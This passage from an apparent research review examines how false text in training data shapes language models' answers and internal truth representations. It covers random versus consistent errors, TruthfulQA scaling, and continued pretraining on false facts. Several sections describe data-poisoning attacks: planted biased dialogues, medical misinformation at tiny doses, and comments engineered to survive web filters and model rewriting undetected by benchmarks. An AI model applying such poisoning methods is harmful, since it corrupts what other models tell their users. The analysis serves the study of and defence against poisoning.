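Ravfogel and colleagues removed the sources and their styles. Each of their training examples has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One example might say that France's capital is Paris and that Churchill's nationality is British. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can detect a false example only by comparing what it reads with what it has memorised.

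In this setup, whether the first statement is true determines whether the second is. When there are very many possible attributes, a model that tracks truth therefore needs $H_2(\rho)$ fewer bits to predict the second attribute. The difference is one bit when half of the examples are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and 0.01 bits when 99.9% are.

Most of the experiments used 99% true examples and a single-layer network, which learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes. It then always gave the memorised answer a probability near 1, even when the first statement was false and the second attribute was therefore random. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly began to separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident in its memorised answers after false statements,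 which lowered its loss.

The separation arises from a cancellation. When the input is "France" followed by "Paris", the first token contributes a vector for the expected answer and the second contributes roughly the negative of that vector, so little remains. "France" followed by "Rome" leaves a larger remainder. The network then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. For example, if the signal for the next answer has length 1, and the remainder is 0 after a true statement and 2 after a false one, at right angles to the signal, then the total length after the false statement is $\sqrt{5}$. Rescaling to length 1 shrinks the signal to $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, and the network spreads its prediction over more answers. In the trained network, a linear probe could separate true from false statements only after the rescaling.

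When all the training examples were true, the fully trainable network never developed the separation between true and false statements, although a simpler version with fixed attention did. With 99.9% true examples, the separation still emerged, but later. So in this toy setting, a small amount of false text makes a truth direction useful.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained transformers with up to nine layers on simple English sentences, again pairing each sentence with another of the same truth value. They trained each model on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the separation would carry over to other kinds, as the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2 did.

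They also tested Llama 3 8B, an already trained model, on sentences about which language a person speaks. Two false sentences placed before the test sentence made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable than two true sentences did. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. Both results fit the theory. However, a model that just continues a visible pattern of wrong answers would respond to the false sentences the same way. Tests on an already trained model also can't show what caused its truth direction to form.

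### Random errors and consistent errors

The false attributes in these experiments were all random, so no wrong answer appeared often enough to compete with the right one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with consistent ones. The main corpora contain 5,000 maths problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. A random error might turn $6x + 15 - 4x$ into $2x + 11$ instead of $2x + 15$. A consistent error applies the same false rule to every problem of a given type, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab + c$.

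Measuring a preference for the correct solution is harder than it looks. Suppose that a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and that a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The model is only reproducing the even mix of right and wrong in its data, yet the right answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong one. A test that compares pairs of answers would report a strong preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

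$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A share of 50% means the model has only matched the frequencies in its data. The table gives this share for both kinds of error. It also gives pair accuracy under random errors, which is how often the correct solution scores higher than the one wrong solution in the corpus.

| Weights in the model | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, consistent errors |
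|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solutions to problems with random errors held 59.0% of the probability, 9 points more than frequency alone would give them. Comparing each correct solution only with the wrong one in the corpus gives 77.6%, and pair accuracy gives 87.4%, so these measures overstate the preference threefold and fourfold, respectively. A second corpus, built differently, gave 59.4% of the probability to correct solutions at the same model size.

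Small models spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in their training data, so their low shares don't show a preference for error. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability.

Models of all four sizes showed no preference for truth when the errors were consistent. The shares fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

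Krestnikov repeated the comparison with newer Qwen3-style models of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, testing them on problems outside the training data. The correct share was 54.5–56.8% with random errors and 49.3–50.7% with a consistent rule. In another version, the wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model could learn this pattern and predict the wrong answer, and the correct share fell to 43.1–44.7%.

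Even after this drop, the model with 474 million weights favoured the correct answer over the predictable wrong one, giving it 65.1% of the probability shared between the two. The rest of the false probability went to other wrong answers, so the drop may reflect less certainty about arithmetic rather than a preference for the false system. The training corpora for the different versions also contained different problems, which makes the comparison less reliable.

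The paper's title refers to the idea that learning to predict text amounts to compressing it. A model can store one false rule compactly but has to memorise random errors one by one, so training might favour the more compact system. Two experiments designed to show this failed. In the first, using two false rules instead of one, with a random choice between them for each problem, raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79% but left the correct share at about 48%. In the second, a single false rule that required the model to store more constants didn't raise the share either. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that an earlier version of the paper had based on such results, and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they establish.

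The withdrawn experiments also produced an exception. The simplest rule in the series with added constants was a single consistent error, but the correct share was 55.6% at 86 million weights and 62.6% at 3.5 million. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference, so we can't say that training never favours truth over a consistent falsehood.

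### Random noise in GPT-2

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on about nine billion tokens of ordinary web text. They left the input text unchanged but replaced a chosen share of the training targets with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", for example, the target might be "umbrella". Such random targets rarely produce a plausible false claim, and they almost never produce the same one twice.

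When half of the targets were random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, even though this model was trained for longer so that it saw as many correct targets as the uncorrupted one. When the amount of training was held fixed, so that random targets replaced correct ones, the loss rose to 3.65. Peng and Jin describe the models as remarkably resilient, but an increase of 0.72 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by about half.

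A simple calculation accounts for most of that increase. A model that had learned English as well as before, but had also learned that half of its targets were random, would assign half of its probability to random tokens. This would halve the probability of every sensible continuation and raise the loss on clean text by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, close to the observed 0.72. The model seems to have learned how noisy its targets were while still learning English almost as well as before.

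The noise did make training harder. With half of the targets corrupted, the model failed to converge at the usual batch size, so Peng and Jin used batches twelve times as large. They also compared the directions in which individual examples push the weights at the start of training, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between clean examples averaged 0.52, and that between corrupted examples averaged 0.001. In a large batch, the pushes from correct examples therefore add up, while those from random errors largely cancel.

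Errors in the same direction shouldn't cancel out. Peng and Jin tested this in image classifiers rather than language models, using CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. When half of the labels were wrong at random, accuracy was 85.35%. When every wrong label was instead the next category in the list, so that all mislabelled pictures of one category had the same label, accuracy fell to 40.72%.

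### Consistency against quantity

These theories and experiments suggest that the consistency of false data matters more than its amount, but the image results support this only in part. When a third of the labels were wrong, accuracy was almost as high with consistent errors (87.99%) as with random ones (89.19%). At that level, the correct label is still twice as common as the consistent wrong label. When half of the labels are wrong, consistent errors make the wrong label as common as the correct one, while random errors are split between nine categories, so the correct label is still nine times as common as each wrong one.

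The proportion of false solutions therefore matters a great deal when the errors are consistent with each other. When Krestnikov raised the share of consistently false solutions from 50% to 60%, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors had a weaker effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model with 86 million weights gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

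Much of the apparent advantage of truth over random error arises because the wrong answers split the probability among themselves. This split still affects what a model writes, since a model that always writes its most probable token can give the right answer just because no single wrong answer is more probable. Krestnikov's models with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. Once the share measure removes the effect of the split, the preference for truth over random error is about 5 to 9 points in the models where it appears.

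False data can be consistent in two ways, which have opposite effects on whether a model can tell true from false. If a source is consistently unreliable, its false statements occur together, and a model benefits from distinguishing them from true ones. If many documents repeat the same wrong answer, that answer competes with the correct one. A conspiracy website may be consistent in both ways, so a model trained on it might adopt its claims in some contexts while still representing them as typical of an unreliable source. None of these experiments tests how that combination affects activations. Ravfogel and colleagues probed activations but used only random falsehoods, while Krestnikov used consistent falsehoods but measured only outputs.

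The preference for truth may also depend on the model's size and type of network. The 59.0% share comes from problems that the model had seen in training. On unseen problems, a GPT-2-style model with 86 million weights gave correct answers a share of 45.5%, and one with 413 million gave them 51.2%. A Qwen3-style model of about the same size as the larger one gave them 56.8%.

The toy corpora also leave out most of what could expose a consistent falsehood. In a real corpus, the claim that Berlin is the capital of France would conflict with sentences about embassies, elections and train journeys. Krestnikov introduced similar conflicts by adding checks to the maths problems that tied the false rule to other calculations. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the one with 86 million weights. These results don't include the share measure, so they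 may overstate the benefit. On Wikipedia paragraphs with names consistently replaced, such as "Japan" for every "France", models of the same sizes showed no preference for the original text. But half of their training paragraphs contained replacements, a far higher proportion than any single falsehood could reach in a web-scale corpus.

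## False content in the pretraining data of larger models

When a false claim is common in a web-scale corpus, it is usually because many people believe it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat such misconceptions. Its 817 questions are ones that some people would answer falsely, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, repeated the myth that you may develop arthritis.

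Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is probable given the text the model learned from. Other errors occur because the model has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Larger models fit their training text better, which should make arithmetic mistakes rarer but imitative falsehoods more frequent. Lin and colleagues therefore expected larger models to be less truthful on these questions.

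### Imitative falsehoods and model size

The 2021 results matched that prediction. The table shows human ratings of answers from four sizes of GPT-3. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so "No comment" counts as truthful, though not as informative.

| Weights in GPT-3 | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
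| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

As model size increased, the share of truthful answers fell by almost half, but the share that was both truthful and informative rose slightly. The drop came mostly from larger models giving false answers where smaller models had given true but uninformative ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered only "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

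To check whether odd wording caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

The choice of questions is a more serious concern, because the researchers selected 437 of them after discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.378 at the smallest size to 0.258 at 6.7 billion weights, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion. The selection may therefore explain part of the decline at the largest size. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that was not used to select questions, also declined, from 43.6% truthful answers at 125 million weights to 26.8% at 6 billion.

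Lin and colleagues inferred that the models had learned these errors from their training text, but did not count how often each misconception appears there. A model could also learn a false answer from an accurate document, since a page that calls the belief about broken mirrors a superstition still contains the words "seven years of bad luck".

Later models did not show this decline with size. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models on a multiple-choice version of the test, where the largest Anthropic, Gopher and InstructGPT models scored higher than smaller ones. Anthropic had trained its models to answer as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies were always present. Without this training, their scores fell with size as GPT-3's had, so later training produced the improvement in this family. Gopher's developers had filtered its pretraining data more heavily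 for high-quality and scientific sources, which may also have helped.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares 63 base models (models with no chat training) from 16 families. In most families, truthfulness fell with size among the smaller models and rose among the larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion weights in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, which Amin describes as trained on curated data, showed no decline at any size tested. Amin attributes this to the curation, but concedes that the comparison between Qwen generations can't separate its effect from that of other changes in training.

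The turning points are uncertain. For the eight Pythia models, Amin estimates the turn at 3.5 billion weights, with a confidence interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Yet across the whole family, up to 12 billion weights, truthfulness and scores on a reasoning benchmark have a correlation of −0.989. A correlation that close to −1 makes a turn within the family unlikely.

High scores on the multiple-choice test can also come from shortcuts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. Lin and colleagues originally scored each answer separately, but many later testers showed models all the options at once, which lets a model pick the odd one out. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They estimate that the best model they tested on it,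 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was close to a human baseline. But *Judging by the Cover* finds that six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations, still help separate true from false answers in the two-option version. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that misconceptions in pretraining text no longer affect models.

### False comparisons planted in the corpus

TruthfulQA can't isolate the effect of false text, because nobody varied how much of it the models were trained on. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) varied this amount in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of general text, about 5% of the data used to fully train OLMo, the open model family they copied.

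In the experiment on beliefs, 0.1% of the tokens (about 100 million) came from short dialogues that always favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were factual, and the dialogues gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. Another fifty compared competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the researchers chose the favoured product at random.

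Zhang and colleagues set aside ten questions about each comparison. For each question, they compared the probabilities of two answers, one that agreed with the planted preference and one that contradicted it. They ran this test after two rounds of chat training, first fine-tuning on example conversations and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

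The poisoned models, whose training data contained the planted text, still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did. This held for both facts and products, with no clear pattern by model size. In free-form text, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave wrong areas for both states.

The 100 million tokens of dialogues were a small share of the corpus, but they repeated each claim many times. There were about a million tokens for each of the 100 comparisons. Each comparison had only 40 training questions, so if a dialogue ran to 50 tokens, the models saw each one about 500 times. The held-out questions were about the same comparisons, so the results show that the preference carried over to new wording, but not that a model would use the false height of Mont Blanc in some other task.

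Zhang and colleagues also report an effect at 0.001%, but in a different experiment, where a trigger phrase made models write gibberish. They did not test effects on beliefs below 0.1%.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a much smaller amount of false content in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the article. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, was enough to make medical errors likely.

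At that dose, TechSpot reports, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. A model trained on the original data also makes medical errors, so this figure is hard to interpret without that model's error rate. TechSpot adds that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on untargeted medical subjects. If so, the false text changed more than the models' stored answers about the targeted subjects. To show that the falsehoods caused this spread, researchers would need a control model trained on accurate articles about the targeted subjects.

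Such a model isn't easy to detect, according to Hackaday. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since their poisoned models did not differ significantly from clean ones on eight standard benchmarks. This is unsurprising for the false comparisons, because a general benchmark is unlikely to include a question about whether a hippopotamus outweighs an elephant.

### False web content and data curation

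In an interview with NYU Langone, Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team ran the medical study, blames the vulnerability on unverified training data. Developers filter web pages before training, but mostly for quality rather than truth. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in public comments would survive this filtering. The researchers edited stored copies of web pages, not live sites, and ran them through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

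About 3.4% of sampled pages had public comments. Text extraction preserved the planted comment in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the pages that reached the filters passed them. The chance that planted text on a randomly chosen page would reach the training set is the product of the three:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

This is about 0.13% of pages rather than tokens, calculated as if every page with comments had a planted one, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.1% dose in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

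The filters assess a whole page by features such as its language, repetition and writing quality. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. In one test, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed nearly all planted strings of random characters, but planted claims survived in 65.3% of documents. Those claims asserted that one thing was better than a similar one, so the figure may not apply to plain factual errors.

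Graf and colleagues then pretrained their own models on web text that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, these models preferred the favoured name than clean models of the same size did.

| Weights | Before chat training, 0.001% of tokens | Before chat training, 0.1% of tokens | After chat training, 0.1% of tokens |
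|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the shift before chat training grows with model size. But the models were trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the larger ones also got more planted text, from roughly 26,000 tokens for the smallest model to 520,000 for the largest. The growth could come from either model size or the amount of planted text. At the highest dose, the shift is about the same at every size, which suggests that more planted text would have added little.

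Chat training removed most of the shift in the two largest models, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after chat training in models of up to 7 billion weights. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the difference, because the largest model in the table was trained on about 52 million tokens for a single comparison, far more than Zhang and colleagues used for each of theirs. The two groups' different chat data may matter, but how well planted preferences survive chat training is unsettled.

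Brand preferences are also an imperfect stand-in for false beliefs. The clean models chose the favoured name 51% to 57% of the time, so the training text had almost no contrary preference to overcome. By contrast, ordinary web text trains a model to prefer Everest over Mont Blanc, and false text has to compete with it.

### Missing controls and missing activations

Both groups compared poisoned models with models that were not trained on the planted text. Neither included a matched control, which here would be a model trained on the same number of dialogues stating that Everest is taller.

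The lack of a control trained on true dialogues matters little for the preference itself, since true dialogues would hardly push a model toward Mont Blanc. It would matter much more for a comparison of activations, because repeated text on any subject can change how a model encodes that subject. The compute required doesn't rule out such a control at moderate sizes, since Graf and colleagues pretrained each 1.3-billion-weight model in about nine hours on four servers.

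None of the pretraining experiments described here compared the activations of poisoned and clean models. Lin et al., Zhang et al. and Graf et al. measured answers or answer probabilities, and the accounts of the medical study describe only what its models wrote. These studies show that false pretraining text can change a model's answers, but not how it changes the model's representations. A model that prefers Mont Blanc might encode the claim the same way it encodes accepted facts, or only as the usual reply in a certain kind of dialogue.

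Amin compared how attention heads represent reasoning and truthfulness in 40 models. In 38 of them, no head represented the two in opposing directions. But the models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of false text.

Researchers also can't get a useful "before" measurement for pretraining, because a model's random starting weights encode no facts. They have to compare two fully pretrained models, which may encode the same fact along different directions. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Other researchers could fit truth probes on these models and test whether the probes classify "Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest" as true before chat training, and whether they still do afterwards.

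## Continued pretraining on false statements

Continued pretraining starts with a model that has already learned facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers can therefore compare the model before and after it trains on false statements, which they can't do with initial pretraining. Continued pretraining also takes little enough compute to repeat with different shares of false text, and with true text as a control.

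### Fifty-two facts and their substitutes

Churina and colleagues drew on a published list of general-knowledge questions and added others on mathematics, chemistry and translation. GPT-5 proposed a plausible wrong answer to each question, such as Marseille for the capital of France, and a researcher checked each answer. The training passages imitate encyclopedias, news stories, forums, academic prose and social media posts. In the false version of a news story about a street hockey tournament, players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck.

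The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. A full run has roughly 11,600 updates of up to 1,024 tokens each, so a model trains on nearly 12 million tokens, or about 230,000 per fact. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. The last column gives the average logit difference for the 3-billion-weight model at the end of training, which is the log-likelihood difference computed on the answers' first tokens.

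| False passages | Items with the false answer | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

Other figures in the paper are higher. The abstract of the 2026 revision reports a rate above 55% for corpora that are only half false. The 2025 version gave 21–28% at the lowest share of false text, over 60% for most models when half the text was false, and 79–91% at higher shares. The rate rises with the share of false text in every set of figures, so this trend is more reliable than any single rate.

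With 52 facts tested, each one accounts for about two percentage points, so a rate of 5–9% means three to five facts. At a rate of 30%, the standard error is about 6 points, which is too large to show how the rate varies with model size. The 2025 version found no steady trend with size.

A model that stops giving the true answer doesn't always give the false one. In one run at the lowest share, 8% of answers were false, 64% were correct and 28% were neither. Churina and colleagues also asked the hockey question in ten formats and listed the first answer they counted as flipped in each. Five of the ten answers mention a ball, four describe a disc, which is what a puck is, and one reads "done and dusted. Time to celebrate." In some of these flips, the model has stopped following instructions rather than adopted a falsehood.

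### Sudden flips and late layers

The model's preferred answer to many items flipped between one saved checkpoint and the next, and Churina and colleagues describe these changes as abrupt. But apart from some extra checkpoints early in training, they saved the model only after every tenth of a run, or more than a million tokens, which can make a gradual change look sudden. A yes-or-no measure can do the same. If the logit difference falls steadily from +2 to −2, the preferred answer still switches at a single point, when the difference crosses zero.

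The logit lens, which reads a provisional answer from each layer, showed most of the change near the output. For the question of which animal runs fastest, the false answer was the tiger. After training on false passages, the model with 3 billion weights still scored "cheetah" above "tiger" through layer 24 of 36. The cheetah score minus the tiger score crossed zero around layer 28 and was −11.5 at the output, which makes the first token of "tiger" about 100,000 times as probable as that of "cheetah". In an early checkpoint of the same model, the final difference was +4.5, so "cheetah" was still more probable.

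The pattern varied between facts. When the model had to choose between a zebra and an okapi, its preference reversed at layer 9. Only the late reversal remained when the researchers averaged over all 52 questions.

Churina and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the correct fact and then fails to maintain it. The lens results give limited support for this. In the middle layers, the average difference was close to zero even at the early checkpoint, so there was little preference for later training to reverse. The lens also put "cheetah" 18 ahead at the embedding layer. No layer has processed the prompt by then, and the last token's vector contains nothing from the rest of the question, so this lead can't reflect knowledge about animals.

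Activation patching tests more directly where the false answers are stored, and it reversed up to 56.8% of the flips to false answers. Reversing a flip by patching near the output is weak evidence of where the false answer is stored, because an activation copied into a late layer can already contain a different answer. The flips that patching did not reverse suggest that training also changed other parts of the network.

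The false answers carried over less strongly when the researchers asked the questions in Russian. Perhaps the training changed how the models handle English phrases more than it changed a representation shared between languages. The models' weaker Russian could also explain the result.

### Explanations, logic and a true-text control

Churina and colleagues also gave the models their own false answers and asked them to explain these. After 100 to 300 updates, the explanations were often fluent. One model wrote that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons (it has two). Later in training, the answers stayed false but the explanations stopped making sense. When asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, one model's response was a request for tips on neighbourhoods for a long weekend, while another model only repeated "5 × 6 = 25".

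The prompt supplies the false answer and asks for reasons, so an assistant may give a fluent explanation without believing the answer. The researchers nevertheless take these explanations as a sign that the models had internalised the false facts. Giving the same prompts to the starting model would show how much of this behaviour is ordinary compliance. The later collapse looks like imitation of the training posts. It also occurred in a 7-billion-parameter model when only 10% of the passages were false, so it doesn't require a large share of false passages.

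The results on general tests were stranger. The table shows scores on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, and on a logic test. The rows for false training give the range of average scores across the four shares of false statements. The row for true training covers the late checkpoints for HellaSwag and all checkpoints for logic.

| Model and training | HellaSwag | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, before training | 0.529 | 0.860 |
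| 3 billion, false passages | 0.367–0.408 | 0.790–0.809 |
| 3 billion, true passages only | about 0.36–0.38 | about 0.74–0.90 |
| 7 billion weights, before training | 0.579 | 0.472 |
| 7 billion, false passages | 0.309–0.365 | 0.733–0.814 |

In Churina and colleagues' control, training on true passages lowered the HellaSwag score about as much as training on false text did. This result contradicts their claim that false text caused the drop. They also attribute the gain in logic to false text.

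Logic scores improved only in the larger model, and no copy of that model was trained on only true text for comparison. Before training, it scored far below the smaller model, which suggests a problem with how it answered the test. Its score rose to 0.778 when 10% of the passages were false and to 0.780 when all of them were. If false text caused the gain, more of it should have had a larger effect. The model more likely learned to answer in the expected format.

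### A capital city as a decision

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether training on a false fact affects a model's decisions as well as its direct answers, using matched training on the true fact for comparison. In the main comparison, they added 1,000 sentences about the capital of each target country, naming either the true capital or a false one.

Their test is a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards. The model can't see the cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. This is one possible board for France:

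| Card | Questions that name the card |
|---|---|
| Paris | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Berlin | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| Madrid | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Oslo | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Cairo | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Lima | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Tokyo | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| Rome | none |

Question 2, for example, asks whether the capital of France is Paris, Oslo, Lima or Tokyo. A model that consistently treats Paris as the capital answers yes to questions 1, 2, 5 and 6, while one that consistently treats Berlin as the capital answers yes to 1, 3, 4 and 6. The rule picks the city whose expected answers match the model's. If no city matches exactly, it picks the one whose expected answers differ from the model's on the fewest questions. The expected answers for any two cities differ on four questions, so one mistake never changes the choice.

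Mixed answers can select a third city. Suppose the model says yes only to questions 1, 3 and 5. Its answers match Berlin on questions 2 and 3 and Paris on 4 and 5, and its answer to 6 is a mistake. The nearest card is now Madrid, which differs by one answer, while Paris and Berlin each differ by three.

The table gives averages over five runs per model. "Direct" is how often the falsely trained model gives the false capital a higher score than the true one when completing a sentence. The other columns compare truthful training (first number) with false training (second number).

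| Model | Direct (%) | False card (%) | True card (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
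| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

In every model, the false card gains only 1.7 to 14.4 points, far less than the direct answers would suggest. Part of this gap comes from the rule. It picks Berlin over Paris only if the answers favour Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two with a tie-break, so weaker leanings toward Berlin don't affect the result.

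But most of the gap arises before the rule is applied. On a single question that separates the two capitals, the falsely trained 0.5B model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 26.9–28.6% for truthfully trained models. When the same falsely trained model chose directly among all eight cities, it picked the false capital 94.5% of the time. Its trouble was therefore with using the false fact to answer questions about groups of cities, not with handling eight options.

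For the two smallest Qwen models, Tian and Rizoiu used the disagreement between two truthfully trained models as a baseline. Switches from the true card to the false one exceeded this baseline by 8.9 points at 0.5B and 3.1 points at 1.5B. Switches to a third card exceeded it by 11.0 and 3.0 points, so counting only false-card choices misses much of the damage.

### Correct answers that hide a change

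A model can also pass the direct test and still make different decisions. With 500 added false sentences per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest Qwen models preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5B model switched from the true card to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 boards on which the 1.5B model did. Between two truthful models, such switches occurred on an average of only 3 boards at 0.5B and 1.5 boards at 1.5B.

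For the facts that the 0.5B model still got right, the true capital's lead in log probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15, so the model barely ranked it first.

The wording of a request can determine whether a false fact affects a model's answer. Tian and Rizoiu asked 1.5B models trained on false capitals about the currency or continent of a country's capital. One model answered "Euro" when it had to give France's currency immediately, but wrote "London" and then "Pound Sterling" when it had to name the capital first. Across 231 questions, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they didn't.

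Only four of these questions, all put to the same model, passed every check that the model knew the necessary facts. A model can also recall France's currency without recalling its capital, so the answer "Euro" isn't evidence that it still believes Paris is the capital. The example does show that once a model has written a false statement, that statement can affect the text that follows.

In one experiment, the 1.5B model was trained on text in which false capitals replaced the true ones throughout. Tian and Rizoiu then trained it on true statements until it preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. This correction unexpectedly reduced its accuracy in the card game to 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. A model first trained on true capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction.

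The corrected model's answers had become nearly unrelated to the questions. It said "true" to 50.1% of questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. It had not gone back to the false capitals, which it chose on only 25 of 825 boards. This result comes from three runs of one model. Correction had mixed effects on the game when the false sentences had been added alongside true ones instead of replacing them. In tests with other models, the truthfully trained controls also lost the ability to play, so those tests can't show whether the earlier falsehoods caused the loss.

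A broad exam like MMLU is a poor substitute for such tests. Training on true statements lowered MMLU accuracy nearly as much as training on false ones. Repeated runs mostly agreed, although one truthfully trained model did so badly that its falsely trained counterpart scored 10.4 points higher. Comparison with a truthfully trained model can also reveal a loss that comparison with the starting model misses. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model trained on a false capital scored 72.1%, the same as the starting model but 1.16 points below its truthfully trained counterpart.

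In the spleen experiment, MMLU did not detect the false claim. The model's answers to all 12 targeted questions about the spleen's location showed that it had adopted the false side of the body, but it correctly answered both MMLU questions on the topic.

### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiments used real Facebook posts that said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, including 24 who were charged over fires allegedly lit deliberately. One group of models trained on the posts, a second on corrected versions and a third on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

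The models then answered 12 prompts about the fires, and ten of the prompts didn't mention arson. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected text and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would miss more than half of the false answers.

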